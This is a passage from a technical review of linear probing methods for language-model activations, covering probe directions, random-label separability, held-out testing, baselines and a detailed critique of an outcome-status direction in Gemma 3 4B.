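In the worked example, settlement shifts activations by 2 along both coordinates, so the displacement direction, in which the property shifts activations, is (1, 1). The reading direction, which best predicts the property, is (9, 1), about 39 degrees away. It gives the second coordinate little weight because a shift of 2 is hard to detect in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 3.

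*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why a large classifier weight is not evidence that a brain region is involved in a task, an inference brain researchers often made. In one example, the first sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, even though the second sensor contains none of it. In another example, the class averages differ only at the first sensor, but the noise at the two sensors is correlated, so the best weights are (1, 2), which use the second sensor to cancel noise in the first. Similarly, a large probe weight on a coordinate of a language model's activations does not show that the property affects that coordinate.

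Haufe and colleagues also showed that multiplying the weights of the reading direction by the covariance matrix of the data gives the displacement direction. In the worked example, multiplying (9, 1) by the variances, 1 and 9, gives (9, 9), which points the same way as (1, 1). The formula uses the covariance of both classes together, but for discriminant analysis this changes only the length of the result. The two directions always coincide when the coordinates have equal variances and are uncorrelated.

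In real models, a probe's weights point in very different directions before and after the conversion. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict, from an activation in the model's written-out reasoning, whether copying that activation into a run without such reasoning would produce the right answer. They compared directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between the unconverted and converted weights was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, while the converted weights had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference of means. The unconverted weights also varied more than the difference of means across different subsets of questions. The two least similar versions of a probe had a median cosine of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the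 difference of means.

Logistic regression or discriminant analysis is usually the better first choice for a researcher who only wants to detect a property. The difference of means suits steering, because adding it moves the average activation for open prompts to the average for settled prompts. Walsh and Barkett used the difference of means for both detection and steering, so their results may understate how well a linear probe could detect outcome status at layer 18.

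### Why equally accurate probes can point different ways

Many directions can separate two classes equally well. In the worked example, the weights (1, 0) give a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the weights (4, 1) give a gap of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Both gaps equal 2 standard deviations, so both directions have a pairwise accuracy of 92%.

With more coordinates, the directions can be much further apart. Suppose the activations had a third coordinate with the same value in every prompt. The weights (9, 1, 0) and (9, 1, 100) would then rank all prompts identically, although the cosine between them is only 0.09. Regularisation would favour the first, because it penalises the weight of 100, which has no effect on the ranking.

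Real activations have many directions in which they hardly vary. According to Ying and colleagues, their data from Llama-3.3-70B had fewer than 100 effective dimensions, in a space of 8,192. A probe that they trained on truths by definition had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, although its direction had a cosine close to zero with that of a probe trained on empirical facts. They proposed weighting the cosine between two probes, A and B, by the covariance matrix of the test data, C:

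(w_A · C w_B) / √((w_A · C w_A)(w_B · C w_B)).

This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same prompts. Across pairs of datasets, this correlation explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

A low ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that two probes detect different things. Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine when they found nearly perpendicular directions with and without an instruction, so this limitation applies to their result. They also tested the probes trained on bare statements on prompts with the instruction. Performance dropped sharply for simple and negated facts, but only at certain layers.

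## Testing separation on held-out prompts

A direction can separate the prompts used to compute it even if the labels are meaningless. Activations have thousands of values, so two groups of prompts will always differ by chance in some of them. Researchers therefore test a direction on held-out prompts, which they did not use to compute the direction or choose its layer.

### Separating random labels

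If three points in a plane do not all lie on one line, a straight line can separate them into two classes however they are labelled. For four points at the corners of a square, straight lines can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

In d dimensions, a linear probe with a threshold can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points. The points must be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. To see why, write 1 and −1 for the two labels and look for weights w and a constant b such that

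w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every prompt i. Each prompt adds one equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns: the d weights and b. In general position the equations are independent, so they have a solution as long as they don't outnumber the unknowns.

Activations in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 values (Lee, 2026, *When Language Describes the Impossible*). Walsh and Barkett had 756 training pairs, or 1,512 prompts, so fitting a linear probe to every label gives 1,512 equations in 2,561 unknowns (2,560 weights and a bias). If the activations were in general position, a probe could separate these prompts perfectly even with random labels.

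Several thousand prompts would not be enough to prevent this. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of N points a linear classifier can produce. With a threshold, the number is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the square this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The classifier can produce exactly half of all labellings when there are twice as many points as unknowns, a result that *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives. For Gemma that means 5,122 prompts. The change around this number is abrupt. By an approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, the share of labellings that a probe can fit is 99.9% for 4,900 prompts and 0.1% for 5,350.

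Perfect separation is also common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to six datasets at each of 28 layers, and in 152 of the 168 cases at least one classifier made no errors on its training prompts. The labels were real, so part of this separation probably was too, but training accuracy does not measure how much.

Real data may not be in general position. In that case, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, the number of randomly labelled points a classifier can fit depends on how many dimensions the data span. If Gemma's activations spanned only 100 dimensions, a probe could fit almost none of the possible labellings of 1,512 prompts. But activations that vary only slightly in most directions still span all of them, and an unregularised classifier can exploit tiny differences by giving them very large weights,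 which regularisation makes harder.

### How the difference of means fits noise

The difference of means also does better on its training pairs than it should, even though it doesn't search for a separating direction. Suppose the labels are meaningless and the d coordinates of the activations vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The difference between the activations of the two prompts in a pair then has a variance of 2 in each coordinate. Averaging over n pairs reduces this to 2/n. The average difference, w, has a squared length equal to the sum of its d squared coordinates, or about 2d/n.

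When we project the training prompts onto w, scaled to length one, the gap between the class averages equals the original length of w:

gap = √(2d/n) standard deviations.

The difference between two projections has a standard deviation of √2, so the pairwise accuracy on the training pairs is about

Φ(√(2d/n) / √2) = Φ(√(d/n)).

With n = 756 and d = 2,560, the gap is 2.6 standard deviations and the accuracy is Φ(1.84) = 97% on the training pairs, but 50% on new pairs. The training accuracy is high because each pair's own difference makes up 1/756 of w, and the dot product of a vector with itself is always positive. This contribution is small in each coordinate but adds up over all 2,560.

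This calculation assumes that activations vary equally in every direction, which they don't. For unequal variances, we can replace d with an effective number of dimensions,

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. D equals d if all the variances are equal, and is close to 1 if one component has nearly all the variance.

| Effective dimensions | Accuracy on 756 training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
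|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 97% | 50% |
| 500 | 79% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 50% |
| 3.6 | 53% | 50% |

The last row comes from Gemma itself. Lee found that two principal components explained 74.4% of the variance at layer 18, so D was at most 3.6. However, Lee used 85 prompts about contradictions and paradoxes. For a direction computed from matched pairs, the relevant variance is in the differences within pairs, and pairing may cancel the largest components. Without those differences, we can't say which row applies to Walsh and Barkett's direction. The number of pairs matters just as much. With 16 pairs, as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 100 effective dimensions would be enough to give 99% training accuracy on pure noise.

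### Five kinds of held-out prompt

Held-out tests differ in how much the new prompts resemble the ones used to compute the direction. The table lists five kinds of test, roughly from easiest to hardest, for a direction computed from prompts like "You sold the shares and took a loss of 200 francs."

| What is new | Example of a test prompt | What would no longer help the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, from old templates | You sold the shares and took a loss of 350 francs. | memory of individual prompts |
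| Templates | Your broker closed the position, leaving you 200 francs poorer. | fixed sentence patterns |
| Domains | The insurer has paid its final share, and you are 200 francs short. | the vocabulary of one topic |
| Author | a prompt by another person or model | one writer's habits |
| Task format | an outcome followed by a request to place a bet | a particular ending or layout |

The order is only a rule of thumb, and a small change of format can matter more than a change of topic. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested probes for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes for sycophancy (agreement with a user's false belief) were trained on subjects such as geography and tested on arithmetic, with the same template. The best probe's AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.879.

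The deception probes did less well. Each of their training pairs contained the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Every probe scored at least 0.948 on held-out statements of this kind, and four of the five also scored above 0.95 on a new set of 54 examples in which only the instructions differed. These two tests alone would have made most of the probes look almost perfect, but the best score was 0.706 on a set of role-plays in which the answers themselves differed.

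### Leakage and the choice of layer

Leakage occurs when the test prompts share something with the training prompts that new prompts would not. Lee's 85 prompts came from 17 families, each with a problematic statement (such as the paradox of the barber who shaves everyone who doesn't shave himself), three rewordings of it and a coherent alternative. With a random split, a probe could have trained on one wording of the barber paradox and been tested on another. Lee avoided this by keeping each family on one side of the split. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) likewise kept all samples from a story together, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) left entire types of scenario out of training.

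Splitting a matched pair between the training and test sets can make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose the settled prompt about a concert ticket is in the training set and the open one is in the test set. A probe that has learned to associate concert tickets with "settled" will get the test prompt wrong, and if this happens often enough, its accuracy can fall below 50%.

Choosing a layer by its test score is also a form of leakage, because the highest score among many layers will be partly due to luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured this effect by retraining probes for the correctness of medical answers on shuffled labels, using four models and four styles of writing. The average AUROC across all layers was 0.488, close to chance, but the best layer averaged 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one case. Luck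 would not explain the scores with real labels, which were between 0.71 and 0.77, though it could easily explain a best-layer score of 0.6.

One solution is to use three sets of prompts. Jung and colleagues used 300 stories to fit their probes, 100 to choose the layer and regularisation strength, and 100 for the final test. Researchers with less data can choose the layer by cross-validation within the training set, which means repeatedly fitting the probe on most of the set and scoring it on the rest. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* did this, keeping both members of each pair on the same side of every split.

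Lee instead reported the best of 35 depths, layer 18, and corrected the significance test for that choice. None of 1,999 random shuffles of the labels did as well as the real labels at that layer, which gives p = 0.0005, or 0.0175 after multiplying by 35. It is therefore unlikely that the whole effect is luck, but the correction doesn't adjust the score itself, 0.79, which is probably a little too high.

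### Four ways to measure separation

Suppose that a direction gives the following projections for three matched pairs:

| Topic | Settled | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Casino | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Budget | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The settled prompt has the higher projection in every pair, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But no single threshold separates the two classes, because the open prompt about shares has a higher projection than the settled prompts about the casino and the budget. The best threshold classifies four of the six prompts correctly (67%). A threshold of 5, for example, misclassifies the open shares prompt and the settled budget prompt.

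AUROC compares every settled prompt with every open one, including those from other pairs. The settled prompt scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67. The mean projection gap is the average settled projection minus the average open one, or 6 − 4 = 2.

Pairwise accuracy is a good test of whether settlement shifts activations in a consistent direction, because it ignores differences between topics. For the same reason, it overstates how well the probe would classify a single prompt without its partner. It is also imprecise when there are few pairs. Random guessing on 12 pairs gets at least 9 right about 7% of the time.

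Threshold accuracy measures how often the probe would be right in use, but it depends on the threshold still suiting new prompts. If a new prompt format raised all six projections by 10, a threshold of 5 would classify every prompt as settled and accuracy would fall to 50%. Pairwise accuracy, AUROC and the mean gap would not change. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses AUROC partly for this reason. Accuracy can also be misleading when the classes are unequal. Only 17 of Lee's 85 prompts were coherent, so a classifier that never predicted "coherent" would be 80% accurate. Lee therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' accuracies, which would be 50% for such a classifier.

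The mean gap is the hardest of the four to interpret. Its size depends on the length of the activation vectors, which varies between layers, so a gap of 400 could be large or small. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the projections within a class solves this. A few extreme pairs can also dominate the average. For example, if the differences in four pairs are 10, −1, −1 and −1, the mean gap is positive even though the direction orders three pairs wrongly.

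### Baselines

Even a good score on held-out prompts needs baselines for comparison. Each one below tests a different explanation for the score.

| Baseline | Explanation that it tests | What could still explain a better score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the fitting procedure produces high scores from noise | any feature that accompanies the real labels |
| Random directions | the classes differ so much that most directions separate them | a feature that accompanies the labels |
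| Word-count classifier | particular words reveal the label | synonyms or word order |
| Embedding layer | the token at the probed position reveals the label | words that attention has copied from elsewhere |
| Untrained model | random mixing of the tokens is enough | a trained model that copies words more accurately |
| Control task | the probe has memorised a label for each word | a feature that accompanies the labels |

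**Shuffled labels.** The researcher shuffles the training labels, refits the probe and tests it against the real labels or against labels shuffled in the same way. For matched pairs, shuffling means randomly swapping the labels within each pair. *To See or To Please* (2026) randomly divided 1,000 activations from each of three vision-language models into two classes. In cross-validation, the probes' accuracy averaged between 47.8% and 48.6% and stayed at or below 53% at every layer, while probes for whether the model had seen a real image reached at least 99%.

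Shuffling the labels cannot show that a probe detects the property in its label, because it also breaks the link between the labels and any confound. If every correct answer were longer than every wrong one, a probe for length would do well with real labels and fail with shuffled ones. The medical study therefore isn't justified in concluding from its shuffled labels that its probe detects correctness and not some spurious structure.

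Restricting how labels are shuffled can test for a specific confound. The probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on written-out reasoning could have done well by detecting position alone, because copying an early activation produced the right answer more often than copying a later one. The researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved the connection between position and success. The real probes still beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

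**Random directions.** For six models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* drew random directions at every layer and found AUROCs close to 0.5, compared with at least 0.7 for the fitted directions. The individual scores were close to 0.5, not just their average. The average would be close to 0.5 even if individual directions separated the prompts well, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat because they aren't fitted to any data.

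**Word counts.** Lee trained classifiers on the words and short letter sequences in each statement, giving less weight to those common across statements. Their balanced accuracies were 0.49 and 0.52, and a classifier that used only the number of tokens scored 0.54. The probe scored 0.79. But a word-count classifier treats "sold" and "cashed out" as unrelated, so it may fail on new families just because they use new words, while a probe can benefit from the similar activations of related words. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends comparing a probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences, in addition to randomised labels.

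Jung and colleagues used much stronger text baselines. Their probes predicted what kinds of event would come later in a story, and the baselines made the same predictions from a separate model's embeddings of the same text. The probes beat a constant guess for at least the next four events, but beat both main text baselines only for the next one. Even for that event, their advantage was smaller over the text baselines than over the constant guess. For the model OLMo, it fell from 0.229 over the constant guess to 0.090 over the better text baseline, measured in average precision (a ranking score that is 1 for a perfect ranking).

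Lee's probe scored 0.50 at the embedding layer. The setup may have guaranteed this score, because the probe read the final token of a fixed prompt template, and that token was probably the same in every prompt. A probe trained on the average of all the token embeddings would be a fairer baseline.

A probe that beats the embedding layer may also just be detecting words that attention has copied to the probed position. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small neural networks to identify a word's neighbours from its activation in BERT. At layer 3, the networks identified the next word 62% of the time, from a vocabulary of 8,282, compared with about 12% at the embedding layer. The activation at the end of a prompt could contain the word "sold" without containing anything about settlement. An untrained model also mixes information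 between tokens, so it is a stronger baseline than the embeddings. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that this baseline is still inadequate, because training may improve how well a model copies words without teaching it the probed property.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears, so a probe that memorises the tags can also predict them for the same words in new sentences. With ordinary shuffling, a probe can learn nothing that would help on held-out data.

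Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The linear probe's selectivity on the first layer of ELMo was 26.0 percentage points, while the small neural network's was only 4.5. Hewitt and Liang also compared linear probes on ELMo's two layers with a probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input:

| Activations | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
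|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 2 has lower accuracy than layer 1 and only slightly higher accuracy than the untrained network, but it has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from layer 2, so the probe has to rely more on information about grammar.

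Under this interpretation, low selectivity can result from a flexible probe or from activations in which words are easy to identify. The original argument considered only the probe, on the grounds that nothing else could learn random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after its own probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective although other tests suggested the opposite. Comparing two probes on the same activations, or one probe on two sets of activations, avoids some of this ambiguity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) makes the second kind of comparison, using selectivity to follow 12 properties through the training of two language models.

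Control tasks need adapting for probes that classify whole prompts, since each prompt usually appears only once. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave every position in the reasoning a random label, so a control probe could succeed only by recognising positions. A study of outcome status could give each template a random label instead. But in matched pairs, each template appears equally often with both labels, so recognising the template would not help a probe with the real task. Words that accompany settlement are a more serious concern, so a word-count classifier would be the most useful of these baselines for Walsh and Barkett's study, which reports none of them.

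## The direction for settled and open outcomes in Gemma 3 4B

The settled prompt has the higher projection on Walsh and Barkett's direction in about nine out of ten new pairs. The share drops to about eight in ten on prompts that ask Gemma to choose a bet. These prompts are the most relevant to whether outcome status affects the model's choices.

### Prompts and labels

Each matched pair has one prompt labelled "realized_closed" and one labelled "paper_open". Three language models wrote the original prompts: a Sonnet model from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and a fast version of xAI's Grok. The topics range from reimbursements to academic results.

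Paying money and closing a matter do not always happen together, as with the refundable ticket. For topics in which money seldom changes hands, "closed" probably describes what the first label marks better than "realized" does.

Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs to compute the direction and another 756 to validate it. A further 324 pairs consist of behaviour prompts, which Gemma answers with two whole numbers, a wager and a risk level. DeepSeek, which had no part in writing the original prompts, then wrote 28 new readout pairs, used only to test the direction, and 12 new behaviour pairs. The DeepSeek prompts passed a check for overlap with the original ones. For the new behaviour prompts, Walsh and Barkett measured only projections and did not collect Gemma's bets.

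### Two directions at layer 18

Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, according to the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page, so layer 18 is just past the middle. In most of these layers, a token can attend only to the 1,024 tokens before it. A prompt of a few sentences fits within that window, so information about the outcome can reach the end of the prompt well before layer 18.

Walsh and Barkett computed two directions at this layer, both by the difference of means. One uses only the 756 training pairs, and all the scores below come from it. The other uses all the pairs and appears only in a descriptive plot, where settled prompts have higher projections than open ones in every set.

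The plot is weaker evidence for two reasons. First, every pair in it helped to determine the direction. This would hardly matter for the readout prompts, where one pair among so many has little influence, but it matters for the behaviour prompts as a group. If the all-pairs direction covers the three original sets, behaviour prompts supply 324 of its 1,836 pairs (18%), so the plot can't show whether a direction from readout prompts also works on behaviour prompts. Second, Walsh and Barkett centred the projections within each set before plotting, which removes any overall difference between the sets, so the plot doesn't show whether one threshold would work for all of them.

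### Results

The training-only direction gave the following results:

| Prompts | Writer | Pairs | In the expected order | Mean projection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout, training | original models | 756 | 89.2% | 417 |
| Readout, validation | original models | 756 | 91.1% | 413 |
| Behaviour | original models | 324 | 80.6% | 137 |
| Readout | DeepSeek | 28 | 92.9% | 444 |
| Behaviour | DeepSeek | 12 | 75.0% | 123 |

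The direction put 674 training pairs and 689 validation pairs in the expected order. It did slightly worse on the training pairs, whereas overfitting would have made it do better on them. The difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.5, so it could be due to chance.

The mean gaps give a more direct estimate of overfitting. The training gap of 417 is the length of the average difference, w, before scaling. Some of w is the true average shift, δ, and the rest is noise from the particular training pairs. New pairs share the shift but not the noise, so their expected gap is about |δ|²/|w|. Dividing this by the training gap, |w|, gives

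|δ|² / |w|² ≈ 413 / 417 = 0.99.

By this estimate, noise makes up about 1% of the squared length of w. The estimate is uncertain by several percentage points because the two gaps vary by chance, but the ratio would have been close to zero if the labels were meaningless. The direction therefore reflects something the training and validation prompts have in common.

### How much the small test sets can show

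The DeepSeek prompts are a harder test because they have a new author, but there are few of them. The direction ordered 26 of the 28 readout pairs and 9 of the 12 behaviour pairs as expected.

The usual 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n pairs is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. For 26 out of 28 it runs from 83% to 102%, which is impossible at the upper end. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which worked well even on much smaller sets:

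[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The extra terms pull the interval towards 50% when n is small and keep it between 0% and 100%. The interval is 77% to 98% for the readout prompts and 47% to 91% for the behaviour prompts.

For the behaviour prompts, whether the result looks significant depends on the formula. The usual interval runs from 50.5% to 99.5% and just excludes chance, while the Wilson interval includes it. The result also falls short of significance in a one-sided test, since guessing would get at least 9 of 12 pairs right with probability 0.07. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method that treats every true accuracy as equally likely beforehand, which gives a 95% probability that the direction orders more than half of such pairs correctly. The 12 pairs are thus mild evidence that the direction works on new behaviour prompts. The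 28 readout pairs are much stronger evidence, because guessing would do as well less than twice in a million tries.

### Related pairs

The larger sets may contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. Each original readout set has 756 pairs, exactly 27 times the 28 from DeepSeek, and the original behaviour set has 324 pairs, exactly 27 times the 12 from DeepSeek. This suggests that the original sets contain 27 versions of each of 28 basic readout scenarios and 12 basic behaviour scenarios, perhaps nine from each of the three writers. If the direction fails on one version of a scenario, it may well fail on the others.

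Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. A standard correction adds the covariances between results from the same group to the squared standard error. With groups of m pairs and a correlation of ρ between results in a group, this multiplies the squared standard error by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For m = 27 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 6.2, so 756 pairs are worth only about 122 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 28. Putting these reduced numbers into the Wilson formula gives approximate 95% intervals:

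| Prompts | Independent pairs (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout, validation (91.1%) | 89–93% | 85–95% | 75–97% |
| Behaviour, original (80.6%) | 76–84% | 68–89% | 52–94% |

Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction is unreliable for small datasets and prefer a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy. The rough calculation is enough to show that both results are better than chance, even in the extreme case where all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together.

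If the training and validation sets contain versions of the same 28 scenarios, their nearly equal scores rule out memorization of individual prompts but do not show that the direction works on new situations. Scores on the DeepSeek prompts would have the same limitation if DeepSeek received the same list of scenarios.

### The smaller gap on behaviour prompts

The mean gap on the original behaviour prompts is a third of the gap on the validation prompts. It is also smaller on the DeepSeek behaviour prompts (123) than on the DeepSeek readout prompts (444), so the drop is probably not specific to prompts by the original writers.

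The drop is smaller than the raw gaps suggest. If the differences within pairs are normally distributed, pairwise accuracy equals Φ(gap/s), where s is the standard deviation of those differences. An accuracy of 91.1% then corresponds to a gap of 1.35 standard deviations, and 80.6% to a gap of 0.86, so the separation is about a third weaker on behaviour prompts. The raw gap shrinks by about two thirds because the differences also vary less on those prompts (s is about 160 instead of 310).

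The gap could have shrunk because settlement shifts the activations less in behaviour prompts, because it shifts them in a different direction, or both. The gap along a direction of length one is the length of the average difference between settled and open prompts, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that difference and the direction. In behaviour prompts, settlement might shift the activations in the original direction but only by 137, or it might still shift them by 413 but at an angle of about 71 degrees to that direction. Many intermediate combinations of length and angle would also give 137. Walsh and Barkett could distinguish these cases by computing a second difference of means from the behaviour prompts alone and comparing its length and direction with those of the first.

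In the first case, Gemma's activations encode outcome status only weakly in the prompts where it has to choose a bet. In the second, they may encode it strongly, but mostly along a different direction from the one found in readout prompts. Steering with the original direction would then push the activations mostly at right angles to the shift that settlement produces in behaviour prompts. Knowing the angle between that direction and the shift therefore makes it easier to interpret Walsh and Barkett's finding that steering did not reliably change Gemma's risk choices.

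The raw numbers also need care for a reason specific to Gemma. According to *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, a study of 14 models, a few coordinates of Gemma 3's residual stream are far larger than those in comparable models. The study's results for Gemma were very noisy unless the average activation was subtracted first, a problem the other models did not have. Subtracting the average does not change a difference of means, but if the large coordinates also vary from prompt to prompt, a few of them could account for much of the gap of 413. Repeating the analysis with standardised coordinates would test this.

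### Missing measurements

Walsh and Barkett do not report how accurately a single threshold would classify individual prompts. Pairwise accuracy leaves this wide open, because it depends on how strongly the projections of the two prompts in a pair correlate. If the projections follow bell curves with equal spread and a correlation of r within pairs, the best threshold has an accuracy of

Φ(1.35 × √((1 − r)/2))

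on the validation prompts. This is 83% if r is 0, 75% if r is 0.5 and 67% if r is 0.8. Matched prompts share a topic and most of their words, so a high correlation is plausible.

The paper also doesn't give results by topic. If the validation pairs came equally from five topics, for example, perfect scores on four and about 56% on the fifth would give the same overall accuracy of 91.1%. A breakdown of the 67 wrongly ordered pairs by topic would show whether the direction works for both academic results and money.

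The most useful version of the missing word-count baseline would be a classifier trained on the words of the 756 training pairs and tested on DeepSeek's 28 readout pairs. If the classifier also got about 26 right, vocabulary alone could explain the direction's success.

Lepori and colleagues used the same pairwise scoring to separate possible from impossible events, and they included three other baselines that would suit this study. The first compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, the second used random directions, and the third used the first three principal components of activations from ordinary text. They chose the best random direction and the best component by cross-validation, so these baselines were also partly fitted to the data. The principal components would be particularly informative for Gemma, where a few components can account for most of the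 variance. If one of them ordered the pairs nearly as well as the fitted direction, the fitted direction might reflect a broad difference between texts that has little to do with whether an outcome is settled.

All the results come from one layer of one model. Walsh and Barkett suggest trying layers 14 to 22 in future steering experiments, and a readout at every layer would show whether the separation builds gradually or appears suddenly. They used the Qwen models through a hosted service that gave no access to activations. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* reports measurements from the residual streams of Qwen3 models, so researchers could repeat the readout on downloaded versions.

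## Directions for possible, future and staged situations

Researchers have built probes for several other kinds of status, including whether an event is possible, when it happens, when the model learned about it, whether a prompt is a test, and what the model is about to answer. Each of these can vary while outcome status stays the same. All the losses in this table are still open:

| What differs | One open loss | Another open loss |
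|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Storms cost you 200 francs on shares you still hold. | Dragons cost you 200 francs on shares you still hold. |
| Time of the event | You will sell your losing shares tomorrow. | You will sell your losing shares in fifty years. |
| When the model learned about it | Your shares in Nestlé are down 200 francs. | Your shares in a company founded last week are down 200 francs. |
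| Test or real use | a user's message about the loss | a benchmark question about the loss |
| The model's coming answer | a request for a bet that always gets the same reply | a request for a bet that gets varying replies |

The two prompts in each row should have similar projections onto a direction for outcome status, so pairs like these would be a useful check on Walsh and Barkett's direction.

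### Possible and impossible events

Lepori and colleagues computed directions for possibility from sentences that Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote for *Shades of Zero*, a study of how people judge strange events. The sentences come from 70 openings, each with an ending for every category. For "chilling a drink using", the endings are:

| Category | Meaning | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | possible and common | ice |
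| Improbable | possible but unusual | snow |
| Impossible | contrary to a law of nature | fire |
| Inconceivable | meaningless in any possible world | yesterday |

People sorted these events into the four categories consistently. But when Hu and colleagues asked how likely the events were, on a scale from 0 to 100, people rated impossible and inconceivable events equally close to zero. People must therefore use something other than perceived likelihood to tell these two categories apart.

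Lepori and colleagues took the activation at the final full stop and computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the six pairs of categories. They then tested the directions on three other datasets, where events were impossible or inconceivable for different reasons than in the original dataset. The original impossible events broke physical laws, while one new dataset included biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. The original inconceivable events used abstract nouns, as in baking a cake inside a sigh. In the other two new datasets, objects did things that only living beings can do, as in "The laptop bought the teacher."

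The most important baseline was the probability that the model assigned to each sentence. People seldom write about impossible events, so a direction for possibility might only reproduce how probable a sentence is. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories in the new datasets. They also beat random directions and principal components.

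Two sets of adversarial pairs made the comparison harder. In the first, both sentences had the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher." A word-count classifier can't do better than chance on these, but the directions and sentence probability both did well. In the second, the inconceivable sentence had the more fitting vocabulary. For example, a microscope funded scientific research in the inconceivable sentence, and a traveller funded it in the other. Sentence probability was systematically higher for the inconceivable sentence, while the directions still favoured the right one. Principal components also did well on the second set, but only the directions did well on both.

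Similar pairs would be useful for testing probes of outcome status. Suppose a prompt starts with "Your shares are down 200 francs" and continues with either "You sold the shares and kept the bonds" or "You kept the shares and sold the bonds." Both versions use the same words, but the loss is settled in the first and open in the second. A probe that only detected the word "sold" would fail on these pairs.

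The results were much weaker in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In those models, sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable events better than the directions did. Size may not be the only reason, because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and all five larger ones are much more recent. Gemma 3 4B is above the 2-billion threshold.

Lepori and colleagues also found that the distinctions emerged in the same order from small to large models, from early to late layers, and over the training of OLMo-2-7B. Directions separating inconceivable events from the rest appeared first, followed by those separating probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. Young children also find it hard to distinguish improbable events from impossible ones.

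#### How well the directions match human judgements

People often disagree about borderline cases, so Lepori and colleagues tested whether the directions could predict how many people would call an event possible. They projected each sentence onto three of the directions and fitted a logistic regression to people's answers about the other sentences in the dataset. For comparison, they fitted another regression to sentence probabilities. Here are three of the results for Gemma-2-9B:

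| Someone is about to stay awake for… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from projections | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from sentence probability hardly change, while those from the projections fall along with people's answers, but not by as much. So directions computed from clear-cut categories can give intermediate values for intermediate cases. The same might be true of outcome status, where a loss on a refundable ticket could get a value between those of a clearly open loss and a clearly settled one. Walsh and Barkett don't report results for such cases.

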